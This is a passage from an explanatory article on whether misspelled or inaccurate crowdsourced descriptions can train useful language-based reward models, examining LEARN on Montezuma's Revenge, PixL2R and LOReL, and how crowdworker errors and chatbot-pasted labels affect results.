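# Can Noisy, Misspelled Crowdsourced Descriptions Train a Useful Reward Model?

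## What is a reward model, and what goes wrong in crowdsourced descriptions?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's behaviour so that developers can train the system on the scores. It learns to score from labels that people supply, such as descriptions, ratings or examples of good work. Many of these people are crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and their writing contains mistakes. Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a reward model on crowdworkers' descriptions of a video game without correcting the spelling or grammar, and found that it still helped agents learn faster. Whether other developers can leave mistakes uncorrected depends a good deal on which mistakes their labels contain.

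### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. For example, the agent might control a game character that starts at the top of a ladder and has to get to the bottom. Many times a second, the agent observes the game and picks an action (left, right, up, down or jump). The rule it uses to pick actions is its policy. Here the policy is a neural network, which at first picks actions more or less at random. The game gives a reward of 1 when the character reaches the bottom and 0 at every other moment. A learning algorithm then adjusts the network so that actions that led to reward become more likely.

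More exactly, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1. If the character touches the ground at step T, the sum is γᵀ, so a faster descent gives a larger sum. If the character never reaches the ground, the sum is 0.

Until the character first reaches the floor, every attempt scores zero, so the algorithm can't rank an attempt that got nine rungs down above one that never left the top. Random pressing can take a long time to produce that first success. Suppose there are four buttons, the ladder takes ten presses of "down" in a row, and any other press ends the attempt. Random pressing then succeeds about once in a million tries (4¹⁰ is 1,048,576). Real games are easier, since a wrong press on a ladder usually causes only a brief delay.

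Designers often respond with reward shaping, which means adding intermediate rewards, such as a tenth of a point per rung of a ladder. This is easy enough for one ladder, but someone has to write code that reads the character's height from the game, then different code for jumping over a skull, and so on for each new task. Goyal and colleagues wanted non-experts to be able to shape rewards in ordinary English.

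A reward model, a second neural network separate from the policy, can fill the gap. People watch clips of play and write instructions for playing that way. The network trains on these pairs of clips and instructions until it can estimate whether an instruction fits a stretch of behaviour. Given "climb down the ladder", it can then score the agent higher while it keeps pressing "down" and lower while it wanders off, so the agent gets feedback as soon as it starts down the ladder.

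In this arrangement the agent never reads what the crowdworkers wrote. It receives numbers. A typo can hurt it only by changing the numbers.

### Descriptions, preferences and reference answers

Descriptions are one of several kinds of label. Chatbot developers rely heavily on preference labels, where a person picks the better of two outputs and the reward model learns to give that output the higher score. In related work at OpenAI, contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and critique the responses, according to *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026).

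A reference answer is a model solution that a person or program compares with the AI system's output. In 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means roughly "their new job is teaching AI to replace them", a worker under the pseudonym Katya describes joining several hundred people who wrote questions a chatbot user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. One such task took hours, whereas a worker describing a game clip looks at three seconds of play.

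A preference label is a click, so it can only be wrong about which output was better. A description can be misspelled or inaccurate, and either error can occur without the other.

### How crowdwork produces errors

On Mechanical Turk, a requester posts a batch of small tasks at a fixed price each, workers choose which ones to do, and the requester approves or rejects the results. On the task page that Goyal and colleagues published, workers watched the first minute or two of a gameplay video and read two examples, one of which was "Jump once while going left." They then wrote one description for each of six clips, as if telling a friend how to play that way. The page has no rules about how much detail to give or what to call the things on the screen, so one person writes "hop" where another writes "jump," and some people leave out half of what happened.

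Paying crowdworkers per task rewards speed, and the usual quality check is crude. Requesters filter workers by approval rate, the share of a worker's past tasks that other requesters accepted. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, admitted only workers with approval rates above 98% and paid them $1.25 for a five-minute survey. Still, in one version of the survey, run on Mechanical Turk with copying and pasting disabled, 29.4% of responses were low quality. Examples include a bare "yes" to an open question and "traffic jam" in reply to a question about policies for combining personal data.

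Regular contractors who do this work describe similar pressures. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Their median pay was $15 an hour. About 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for, and more than half of those with a time allowance felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. A union has an interest in collecting complaints, but these explain how a willing worker ends up submitting a bad label.

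Some workers are also unwilling to do the task properly. Futurism, citing internal documents from the data company Scale AI, reports that between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors flooded a programme for training Google's models with gibberish, wrong information and AI-written reasoning, and that many of them were paid anyway.

### Sorting the errors

Goyal and colleagues screened their descriptions lightly. They discarded all six of a worker's descriptions if any was empty praise such as "Good game!", or if all six were nearly the same. They published a random sample of 20 from the rest. Several of these are good ("go right and climb up the ladder"). The table shows four of the worse ones and one pairing of text and clip invented for illustration.

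| Description | What is wrong | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| "climbling down the ladder" | Misspelled | Form |
| "using the ladder on standing" | Ill-formed; probably means standing on the ladder | Form |
| "ladder dwon and running this away" | Misspelled, ill-formed, and vague about where the character runs | Form and content |
| "wait" | Correctly spelled, almost no information | Content, unless the character simply stood still |
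| "go left", under a clip of a character climbing down (invented pairing) | Faultless English, wrong behaviour | Content |

A form error is a mistake in spelling, grammar or wording that still lets a reader work out the meaning. A label has a content error if it is empty, incomplete or wrong about the behaviour it accompanies. As "wait" shows, sometimes the only way to tell whether a label has a content error is to watch the clip.

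Goyal and colleagues say that their screening never checked whether a description matched its clip, and their list gives the text without the clips. The pairing in the last row is therefore invented. "go left" is one of the 20 descriptions on the list, and it may be right for its actual clip. We don't know how many of the descriptions belonged to some other behaviour, and a spell-checker would not have found any of them.

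Some crowdsourced labels in robotics are spelled correctly but have confirmed content errors. Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) note in *MolmoAct2 Action Reasoning Models for Real-World Deployment* that crowdsourced robot recordings often have labels such as "lerobot_test" and "Test run" where an instruction should be.

Errors also differ in whether they follow a pattern. Random errors are unrelated to the behaviour in the clip. A worker might mistype "down" as "dwon", or get bored and type "wait" for whatever clip comes next. Over many clips, "wait" is spread across climbing, jumping and running, so it isn't associated with any one behaviour. Systematic errors recur for the same kind of behaviour, so collecting more data collects more of them. If workers typed "wait" mainly for the clips that were hardest to follow, such as fast jumps, a reward model would learn that jumping is a form of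 waiting.

The 2019 data may have a milder problem. The game has separate actions for jumping on the spot, jumping left and jumping right, and Goyal and colleagues suspected that people use much the same words for all three. They offered this as one reason why their model handled "jump" poorly. Writing "jump" for a leap to the left is accurate but leaves out the direction, and many workers are likely to leave it out.

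Whether errors in preference labels are random or systematic can depend on a worker's mood. Cox spoke to a contractor who had worked on several companies' models and admitted to sometimes picking a response at random without paying attention, and sometimes picking the worst one on purpose. Random picks add noise in no particular direction, while deliberately bad ones all push the reward model towards bad answers.

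Form errors can be systematic as well, for what it's worth. Someone who believes the word is "lader" will write it under every ladder.

### When the worker pastes

The misspelled crowdsourced descriptions from 2019 were at least typed by people. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, crowdworkers can paste in a chatbot's text instead.

How often crowdworkers submit AI-assisted work depends on what one counts, but the only direct observation found a low rate. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the chat histories of 408 workers on the research platform Prolific, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, against their work records. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, with no detectable rise. Most of the workers (68%) had used it for a submission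 at least once, but the heaviest 5% produced 64% of the assisted submissions. The 1% figure excludes other chatbots, which three-quarters of these workers also used more than once a month. It also averages over every kind of study, including those that require little writing.

Writing tasks seem to attract more AI use. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), Prolific participants wrote the morals of stories, a task similar to describing clips, and the researchers discarded about 12% of the morals for resembling AI output too closely. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) recorded keystrokes in three Prolific studies in mid-2025 and found that about 9% of 928 participants had submitted answers they apparently hadn't typed. Some much higher figures measure AI use less directly. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026),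 38% of the people starting an annotation study failed a screen for copying text, which is an upper limit on AI use at that stage because people also copy text to look up a word.

The platform makes a large difference. Xu and Malkin ran the same survey on two platforms in the summer of 2025 and flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific, against 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk, the source of the 2019 descriptions. The samples are small, and the flags rest on suspicious copying and pasting or on the participants' own admission. Two-fifths of the Mechanical Turk group also had closely related internet addresses, so a few operators may run many of the accounts. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) had already estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI to write summaries.

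Pasted text looks like careful work. The answers that Xu and Malkin flagged were more polished than the rest and longer, with a median of 31 words against 12. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers who collect free text from crowds. Of the 44 who had noticed AI-written answers, 43% named overly fluent or generic writing as a giveaway. A requester might once have taken polish as a sign of effort, but it is now also a reason for suspicion.

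The evidence conflicts on whether the polished text is any worse. In Xu and Malkin's study, only 67.4% of flagged participants passed a simple comprehension question, compared with 90.9% of the others. But going by their percentages, 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk and nearly all the others came from Prolific, so the gap may be due more to differences between the two workforces than to pasting. Asher and colleagues studied only Prolific and found that people who outsourced their answers scored higher on the tasks, by up to 1.5 standard deviations, but answered questionnaires less consistently.

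Neither result shows that a fluent description came from a person who paid attention. A chatbot given the clip may well describe it correctly, but one given only the task instructions can produce something like "Move carefully along the platform, avoid the enemy and use the ladder", which would fit many clips from the game. A requester who filters by spelling would keep that sentence and discard "climbling down the ladder". Paying only for approved work doesn't filter out AI-assisted submissions either, since requesters approved 99.6% of those that Sehgal and colleagues identified, about the same rate as for unassisted work.

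Pasted answers also resemble one another. Xu and Malkin's flagged answers had an average similarity of 0.535 to one another, compared with 0.347 among the others, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) found the same in summaries, which were high-quality but homogeneous. Goyal and colleagues had three people describe each clip. If three workers today give the same clip to the same chatbot, and it misreads that kind of clip, the requester gets three well-written descriptions with the same content error.

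## What happened when uncorrected descriptions were used to train a game-playing agent?

Goyal and colleagues tested their reward model, LEARN (LanguagE-Action Reward Network), on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player climbs ladders and ropes through a series of rooms, dodges skulls and crabs, and collects keys. They picked the game because its many objects give people plenty to describe. Agents trained with LEARN's scores completed their tasks about 69% more often than agents trained without them, so the uncorrected descriptions were useful. The experiment can't show whether corrected descriptions would have been more useful.

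### The clips and the screening

Goyal and colleagues cut 2,708 three-second clips from 20 recordings in the Atari Grand Challenge dataset, a public collection of recorded human play. Three workers described each clip, which should have produced 8,124 descriptions. The final dataset has 6,870, about 15% fewer.

The screening probably caused the shortfall of 1,254 descriptions. It discarded a worker's descriptions in whole sets of six, and 1,254 is exactly 209 sets, so the screening could account for the entire shortfall.

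Because of those 209 sets, the experiment isn't a good reason to skip cleaning. Nobody corrected the descriptions, but somebody read them and removed many. In a talk on the work, Goyal and colleagues called this "minimal postprocessing", which is fair, since judging a set of six at a glance is much less work than fixing every sentence in it. The rule is also blunt, because a worker who wrote five good descriptions and one "Well played" would lose all six.

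The rule targets workers who weren't trying and ignores spelling, so it probably removed many of the emptiest descriptions and left the typos in the rest. The remaining text came mostly from workers who made an effort, some of whom spelled badly.

The descriptions may not have contained many typos. Of the 20 in the published sample, two contain a misspelled word and three more are ungrammatical. With so small a sample, the true share with a misspelling could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to about 30%. Still, most of the text that trained LEARN was probably spelled correctly.

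### From button presses to a score

LEARN takes two inputs, a description and a summary of which actions the player took, and does not see the screen. The summary, called an action-frequency vector, lists the share of time steps spent on each action. If the player presses "left" once and then "up" twice, the entry for "left" is 0.33, the entry for "up" is 0.67 and every other entry is 0. The vector has 18 entries, one for each possible Atari action, though eight of the actions make up more than 99% of the training data.

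This summary omits the order of actions, so "left, up, up" and "up, up, left" produce the same vector. It also omits where the character was. A description like "avoid the skulls" can therefore help only if people who are avoiding skulls tend to press particular buttons.

Goyal and colleagues then built matching and non-matching pairs of vectors and descriptions. For a matching pair, they picked two random moments in a recording, computed the vector for the stretch between them and paired it with the description a worker had written for that recording. For a non-matching pair, they either gave the vector a description drawn at random from the rest of the data or kept the description and paired it with a randomly generated vector.

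Drawing descriptions at random also introduces errors unrelated to how workers write. For example, a clip of the character climbing down a ladder might be paired with "go down the ladder", written for another clip, and labeled a mismatch even though the text fits. This can't have been very rare, since six of the 20 published descriptions mention going down a ladder. LEARN could still learn from such data because "down the ladder" appears with downward presses more often in the true pairs than in the random ones.

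LEARN is a fairly small network. One part processes the action-frequency vector, and another, the text encoder, converts the description into a list of numbers. The network joins the two results, passes them through more layers and outputs two probabilities that add up to 1, one for RELATED and one for UNRELATED. Training adjusts the network so that true pairs get a high probability of RELATED and mismatched pairs get a low one.

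Goyal and colleagues tried three text encoders, which differ in how much English they start with:

- InferSent is a ready-made encoder that turns a whole sentence into 4,096 numbers. Goyal and colleagues left it as it was and trained only a layer that shrinks its output.
- GloVe+RNN starts from ready-made lists of 50 numbers, one list per word, which stay fixed. A recurrent network, which processes the words one after another, learns how to combine them.
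- RNNOnly starts from random numbers for every word and learns everything from the workers' descriptions.

An encoder pretrained on more English text needs less training data to learn that "climb" and "go up" are related, but one trained from scratch can adapt more freely to how these workers write about this game.

### From the score to a reward

While an agent trains, the program keeps a running action-frequency vector of everything the agent has done since the attempt began. At each step LEARN compares this vector with the task's description. Call the probability of RELATED p_R and the probability of UNRELATED p_U. Their difference, φ = p_R − p_U, runs from −1 (the actions don't fit the text at all) to 1 (they fit perfectly). The language reward at step t is

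R_lang = γφ(fₜ) − φ(fₜ₋₁)

where fₜ is the vector at step t and γ is the discount factor. The agent trains on the game's own reward plus λ times R_lang, where λ is a number that sets how much weight the language gets.

The formula rewards the agent for improving the match. Suppose the description is "climb down the ladder", γ is 0.99, and pressing "down" raises p_R from 0.5 to 0.6. Then φ rises from 0 to 0.2 and the agent gets 0.99 × 0.2 − 0 = 0.198. If the agent then moves left and p_R falls back to 0.5, it gets 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, which cancels the gain, so it can't build up a score by switching back and forth. Goyal and colleagues also proved that adding rewards of this form leaves the best policy for the task unchanged.

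In this set-up, a typo affects the agent's training only if it changes the encoder's output, then p_R, and then how p_R rises and falls as the agent acts. If a typo lowers p_R by the same amount whatever the agent does, the agent still earns about as much reward as before for moving in the right direction.

### Fifteen tasks

For the test, Goyal and colleagues defined 15 tasks, each with a fixed starting point and a fixed goal in the game. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. They recorded one example run of each task and collected three descriptions of it on Mechanical Turk. The agents never had access to the example runs.

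The task descriptions, which LEARN compared with the agent's behavior, were as rough as the text it was trained on. In their talk, Goyal and colleagues showed one that reads "JUMP TO TAKE BONUS WALK RIGHT AND LEFT THE CLIMB DOWNWARDS IN LADDER".

The agents also trained in different rooms from the ones used to train LEARN, so LEARN couldn't have relied on memorising which buttons people press in a given room. However, its training rooms did contain the same kinds of ladders, ropes and skulls.

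Every agent trained for 500,000 steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each task had ten runs without the language reward and 30 with it, ten for each description. Goyal and colleagues chose the encoder and the value of λ for each task by how well they worked on the other 14 tasks, because tuning them on the task itself would have given the language agents an unfair advantage.

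By the end of training, agents with the language reward had completed an average of 1,529 successful attempts, against 903 for agents without it. The paper reports this as a 60% improvement, but it is 69% (1,529 / 903 = 1.69). The agents with the language reward reached 903 successes after about 358,000 steps, 28% sooner than the agents without it, which the paper rounds to 30%.

These averages cover tasks of very different difficulty. Goyal and colleagues measured how fast an agent learns by the area under its learning curve, and these areas differed between tasks by orders of magnitude. A few easy tasks with thousands of successes could therefore account for most of the 69%.

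Agents trained with the language reward learned significantly faster on 11 of 15 tasks and significantly slower on one, with no significant difference on the other three. Goyal and colleagues then froze the trained policies and ran them for another 10,000 steps. Policies trained with the language reward succeeded significantly more often on eight tasks, with no significant difference on the other seven.

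The tests somewhat overstate the statistical significance of the results because they treat the 30 language runs for a task as independent. Each group of ten shares a description, so a bad description would hurt all ten. Even so, if the language reward were as likely to hurt as to help, a split as lopsided as 11 to 1 would come up less than 1% of the time.

A second group, Cao, Ramachandra and Yu (2023), later got similar results from the same text. In *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, they fed the 6,870 descriptions to BERT, a larger pretrained language model, and replaced the action counts with 15 frames from each clip. Their account of data preparation mentions no spelling correction. They report about 1,750 successes after 500,000 steps, compared with 1,500 for LEARN and 800 without language. They took LEARN's published results as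 their baseline, so this isn't a fully independent check on the original numbers. Their results suggest that the descriptions held more usable information than LEARN extracted, and that reducing behaviour to action counts lost some of it.

### Nine descriptions up close

Goyal and colleagues also checked what LEARN was rewarding in three of the tasks. They calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, between LEARN's score and the share of time the agent had spent on each action. A positive value for "down" means LEARN tended to give higher scores when the agent had pressed "down" more.

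Each task has three descriptions from Mechanical Turk, all for the same start and goal, so comparing the results within a task is a small test of how wording affects them. The table gives four of the actions.

| Task | Description | Left | Right | Down | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | "climb down the ladder" | −0.55 | −0.61 | 0.07 | −0.58 |
| 4 | "go down the ladder to the bottom" | −0.53 | −0.60 | 0.09 | −0.58 |
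| 4 | "move on spider and down on the lader" | −0.49 | −0.60 | 0.10 | −0.54 |
| 6 | "go to the left … under skulls and then down the ladder" | 0.33 | −0.43 | 0.16 | −0.40 |
| 6 | "go to the left and then go down the ladder" | 0.28 | −0.31 | 0.36 | −0.26 |
| 6 | "move to the left and go under the skulls" | 0.27 | −0.48 | −0.63 | −0.25 |
| 14 | "Jump once then down" | 0.51 | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 14 | "go down the rope and to the bottom" | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
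| 14 | "jump once and climb down the stick" | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

In task 4, the misspelled description produced almost the same numbers as the two well-spelled ones. With all three, "down" was the only action that LEARN didn't discourage. This is the experiment's most direct evidence that a typo can be harmless.

This is an easy case, though, because the typo is in "lader", and "down", the word that gives the direction, is spelled correctly. "Dwon the ladder" would have been a harder test for LEARN, since "ladder" only narrows the action to climbing. No action is misspelled in any of the nine descriptions.

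Task 6 shows the effect of a content error. The third description is good English, but it stops at the skulls and leaves out the ladder. With this description, the correlation for "down" drops to −0.63, so LEARN discouraged an action the agent needed to reach the goal. The two complete descriptions made learning significantly faster, while the incomplete one made no significant difference. LEARN correctly scored the agent against what the worker wrote, but the worker had left out half of the task. A spell-checker would have missed this omission, though it would have flagged the harmless misspelling "lader" in another description.

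The language reward slowed learning only on Task 14, and none of that task's descriptions contains a misspelling. For "Jump once then down", the score rose as much with "left" actions as with "down" actions, and hardly at all with "jump" actions. Goyal and colleagues blame the ambiguity of "jump", and add that jumps usually occur together with moves to the left or right.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the second description for the task doesn't contain "jump" and LEARN got it wrong as well. Pressing "left" or "right" raised the score more than pressing "down" did. A similar description from task 4, "go down the ladder to the bottom", worked well, and the main difference is that it has "ladder" instead of "rope". Perhaps players in the training clips often moved sideways around ropes, so LEARN associated ropes with sideways movement, but that is a guess.

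The third description says "stick", presumably a mistake for "rope", yet "down" still ranks clearly above the other actions. The paper reports the slowdown for task 14 as a whole, so there is no way to tell which of the three descriptions caused it.

Nine descriptions are weak evidence, particularly because Goyal and colleagues selected these tasks to illustrate their points. It would be more convincing to sort all 45 task descriptions by type of error and compare how fast the agents learned with each. The runs needed for this already exist, ten for every description.

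### How strong was the competition?

The agents that succeeded 903 times used PPO alone, which explores mostly at random, and they got no reward until they happened to reach the goal. An agent with so little guidance will benefit from almost any hint that points roughly the right way.

In *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023) argue that earlier successes with language rewards came from weak baselines like this one. They trained a reward model on 5,000 clips of Montezuma's Revenge annotated on Mechanical Turk, and took the agents' instructions from game forums. Their tasks were longer than most of LEARN's. In one room, the agent had to go down a ladder, cross by rope to another platform, jump over a skull, fetch a key and return to a door near the start.

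PPO alone failed in all three rooms tested. Adding random network distillation, which rewards the agent for reaching states it hasn't seen before, let the agent solve every room in every run. Adding the language reward as well lowered the success rate to 16.7%, and no run succeeded in the room with the key.

Huang and colleagues used a different reward model and different tasks, so their result isn't a failed replication of LEARN, but it does change how to interpret the 69%. LEARN's agents did better with the descriptions than with no guidance. A misleading reward can do more harm to an agent that already explores well, and such an agent might not succeed despite the errors that LEARN's agents tolerated.

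In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) observed that the success Goyal and colleagues reported was confined to individual sub-tasks, and that the agent struggled in attempts to scale up to the full game. Goyal and colleagues hadn't claimed success beyond sub-tasks. They listed the lack of multi-step instructions among LEARN's limitations, and noted that it ignores the order of actions and the objects on the screen.

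### The missing comparison with corrected text

Goyal and colleagues didn't correct the descriptions because doing so would have taken a lot of manual work. They concluded that their method can "extract useful information from these annotations even in the presence of noise". The experiment supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that the noise was harmless.

To test the stronger claim, Goyal and colleagues would have needed a third group of agents, trained with the same clips and tasks but with corrected text. Agents without language had 903 successes, and agents with uncorrected text had 1,529. If agents with corrected text had reached 1,550, correction would have made little difference. If they had reached 2,500, the errors would have eliminated more than half of the gain from using descriptions. The paper's results are consistent with either outcome. Goyal and colleagues did test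 artificial noise, but they added it to LEARN's output scores, not to the text.

The evidence is very weak, but it suggests that misspellings made little difference. Most of the published sample is spelled correctly, the one typo in the correlation table did no visible harm, and the tasks where LEARN struggled had well-spelled descriptions. Correcting the content might have helped more, for example by changing "jump" to "jump left" where that is what happened. But someone would have to watch the clips to do that, which is much more work than running a spell-checker.

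LEARN can also struggle when the text is clean. *ELLA* (2021), which introduced a rival method for language rewards, tested LEARN in BabyAI, a simple grid world where a program writes the instructions ("open the green door") without typos. LEARN did not repeat its earlier strong performance. One suggested reason is that individual actions reveal less about the task in a changing environment. When the door could be anywhere, for example, the number of left turns doesn't show whether the agent is heading for it. The other suggested reason is that the agents' instructions were more complex than the ones LEARN had trained on.

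Somebody could still run the missing comparison. Goyal's code repository, *rl-learn* by prasoongoyal, links to the game frames and the workers' original text, with each description matched to its clip. A current chatbot could easily correct the 6,870 short sentences, provided it fixes only the spelling and grammar and doesn't fill in missing content. Repeating all the language runs would take 450 runs of 500,000 steps each, or 225 million steps. One graphics card could finish these in a few days at the speeds Huang and colleagues reported for their 2023 experiments on the same game.

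It would be worth correcting the training descriptions and the task descriptions separately. LEARN saw thousands of training descriptions, so the correct text could offset a typo in one of them. An agent trains on a single task description for all 500,000 steps, and if that description has a mistake in an important word, nothing else in the data makes up for it.

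## How much do spelling, grammar and word order matter to the model?

A misspelled word usually does little harm if the words around it still identify the behaviour. How much harm it does depends on which word it is and how the text encoder handles it.

### What an encoder does with "climbling"

The simplest text encoders use a fixed list of every word in the training descriptions. They give each word its own set of numbers, which training then adjusts. They look up whole words without comparing letters, so "climb" and "climbling" start out as unrelated as "climb" and "skull".

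If "climbling" appears in the training descriptions, the encoder has to learn its meaning from the one or two clips whose descriptions contain it. If it first appears in a later task description, the encoder has no learned numbers for it. The program then either drops the word or gives it the general entry for unknown words, which "lader" and "xylophone" would also get.

With this kind of encoder, a consistent misspelling does less harm than one that appears only once. If a worker writes "lader" every time they describe a ladder, the training data contains many examples of "lader", and its numbers end up close to those for "ladder".

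Most newer encoders use word pieces. They have a list of common words and word fragments, and they split any other word into pieces from that list. If the list has "climb" and "ling", "climbling" becomes "climb" + "ling", and the first piece keeps most of the meaning. Other typos lose the meaning when split. "Lader" might become "lad" + "er", which suggests a boy, and "dwon" breaks into meaningless fragments. A large pretrained encoder can partly make up for this because it adjusts the numbers for each piece to fit the surrounding words, and little besides a ladder is likely to follow "climb down the".

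Even if the encoder gets nothing from a misspelled word, the rest of the sentence may still identify the behaviour. Suppose a reward model added up points for each behaviour. "Climb" and "ladder" each give 2 points to climbing up and 2 to climbing down, and "down" gives 3 more to climbing down. "Climb down the ladder" then scores 7 for climbing down and 4 for climbing up. If a typo wipes out "climb", the scores are 5 and 2, and the gap is still 3. If it wipes out "down", the scores are 4 and 4, and the model can't tell the two directions apart. Real networks are more complicated, but there too "climb" and "ladder" provide overlapping information, while no other word in the sentence gives the direction.

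### Which words a reward model used

Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2020) followed up LEARN with *PixL2R*, where they checked which words mattered in practice. They replaced the Atari game with a simulated robot arm that had 13 tasks, such as pressing a button or closing a window. The reward model compared video frames with a description. Its encoder used a fixed word list and learned everything from the crowdworkers' text.

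That text contained only 520 descriptions, about 40 per task, and 264 different words. The screening was stricter than for LEARN. Mechanical Turk workers had to pick the right description of a test video from four options before they could write anything. Automatic filters then removed clearly bad descriptions based on simple measures such as word and character counts.

The paper prints 26 of the descriptions, two for each task, and none has a misspelled word. But the two for one task are "Close the door" and "Open the door." Every clip of a task shows the same action, so at least one of these is wrong. A length filter can't catch this error. It can also affect other clips, because training treats a description as a match for any clip of its task. If the wrong description was in the training portion, it could have counted as correct for up to 79 clips.

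To test word order, Goyal and colleagues replaced the part of the encoder that processes words in sequence with an average of the numbers representing each word. Averaging discards word order, so "down the ladder" and "ladder the down" become identical. They then trained agents on 16 test scenes where a good intermediate reward was known to help. All the agents got a hand-designed reward, and some also got a language reward.

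| Reward | Average successful episodes |
|---|---|
| Hand-designed only | 79.4 |
| Plus language, full model | 126.9 |
| Plus language, word order ignored | 138.3 |
| Plus language, order of video frames ignored | 78.4 |

Ignoring word order did no harm. The language model that ignored it scored slightly higher, but Goyal and colleagues didn't test the difference for significance, so it probably doesn't mean that ignoring word order helped. Ignoring the order of the frames, however, eliminated the whole benefit of language, because opening a window looks much like closing one in reverse.

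An averaging encoder ignores word order, which helps with ungrammatical descriptions. It would turn "using the ladder on standing", from the LEARN sample, into exactly the same numbers as a grammatical sentence with the same five words.

Goyal and colleagues also measured how sensitive the model's error was to small changes in the numbers representing each word, and scaled the results so that the most influential word in a description scored 1. Names of objects and their colours scored high. In "push the green button", "green" scored 1.00 and "button" 0.94. Scores for verbs varied, from 0.83 for "open" in "open the window" to only 0.16 for "pull" in "pull down the lever on the toaster". The verb matters more for the window because a window can be opened or closed, while the toaster lever allows only one action, so "toaster" is enough to identify the task.

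If this is right, the misspelling in "pul down the lever on the toaster" should hardly affect the model's performance, while the one in "opne the window" should hurt it a lot. Goyal and colleagues didn't test this. The measure is also a bit rough, since it gave "to" nearly the same weight as "left" in "slide the green lever to the left".

### When order does matter

An averaging encoder works here because the tasks are simple. Goyal and colleagues point out that with 13 tasks and nine objects, knowing which words are present is often enough to identify the task. That is no longer enough when an instruction has two parts. "Open the drawer, then close the window" and "close the window, then open the drawer" contain the same words, so their averages are identical and the model would reward both orders equally.

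Negation causes a similar problem. "Press the button, not the lever" and "press the lever, not the button" have the same average but opposite meanings. "Don't press the button" is a little easier, because the average includes "don't". But the model could learn what "don't" means only from training descriptions that use it, and people rarely describe what didn't happen in a clip.

An encoder that processes words in order can also misinterpret that order. *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) tested the language models from three robot policies on ten goals that involve the position of one object relative to another. Each goal was worded in two ways, one of which put the reference object first (roughly, "to the left of the mustard, put the butter"). The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, interpreted all 20 text-only instructions correctly. A 4-billion-parameter model from the same family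 got 10 out of 10 with the usual order but only 4 out of 10 with the reference object first. It reversed the relation in all six errors, even though nothing was misspelled. Workers' scrambled grammar could therefore cause serious misreadings when a sentence's meaning depends on its grammar.

### Crowd labels on a real robot

In *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) used crowd labels to control a real robot arm at a desk with drawers and a cabinet. Their reward model, LOReL, compares an image from the start of an attempt with a later one and estimates whether the change fulfils an instruction. A second model predicts what the cameras would show after various movements, and the robot carries out the movements whose predicted result scores highest.

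The training data came from 3,000 recorded episodes of a robot that was still learning, so many show it achieving nothing. Workers on Mechanical Turk wrote 6,000 annotations, two per episode, each phrased as a command. Nair and colleagues don't mention correcting the wording, but they dropped every episode where the workers wrote that the robot did nothing or that they couldn't tell what it was doing, which left 1,600 episodes.

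With the reward model trained on those 1,600 episodes, the robot succeeded in 33 of 50 attempts (66%), with ten attempts at each of five tasks. Success rates ranged from 40% for opening the right drawer to 90% for opening the left one. Ten attempts are too few to draw strong conclusions about any single task, but the overall rate is respectable for a reward learned from a few thousand crowd labels.

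When Nair and colleagues put the dropped episodes back, the average fell to 26%, or 13 out of 50. Workers had often written "do nothing" when they were unsure, and nearly half of the data had labels like this, which can crowd out rarer instructions during training. The filter had removed episodes based on the content of their labels, not the spelling.

LOReL also shows how a harmless difference in wording can produce a wrong label. The most common annotation was "open the left drawer" (140 times), followed by "open left drawer" (101 times). The program that creates mismatched training pairs treats these as different instructions, so some of the mismatches are false, as they were for LEARN. If both annotations of each remaining episode stayed in the data, about 3% of the mismatches drawn from other clips for "open the left drawer" would be false for this reason. A typo such as "open the left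 draw" has the same effect because it is also treated as a different instruction. Nair and colleagues knew about these false mismatches and found that the model learned well anyway.

To test new wording, the researchers used a simulated robot and six tasks. Here a program wrote all the training instructions, such as "turn the faucet right". The researchers then tried commands the model hadn't trained on, including some from nine volunteers who rephrased the originals creatively ("Spin nozzle left"). They compared a pretrained encoder, which uses word pieces, with the same network trained from scratch.

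| Commands | Success with pretrained encoder | Success without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56% | 40% |
| New verb | 51% | 33% |
| New noun | 51% | 39% |
| New verb and noun | 47% | 17% |
| Volunteers' wording | 46% | 21% |

Pretraining improved results by 16 points with the original commands and by 25 points with the volunteers' wording. But the training labels had no human errors, so the experiment tests varied wording rather than crowd noise. A model could handle "nozzle" in place of "faucet" and still fail on the misspelling "fuacet".

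### Typos that appear only in use

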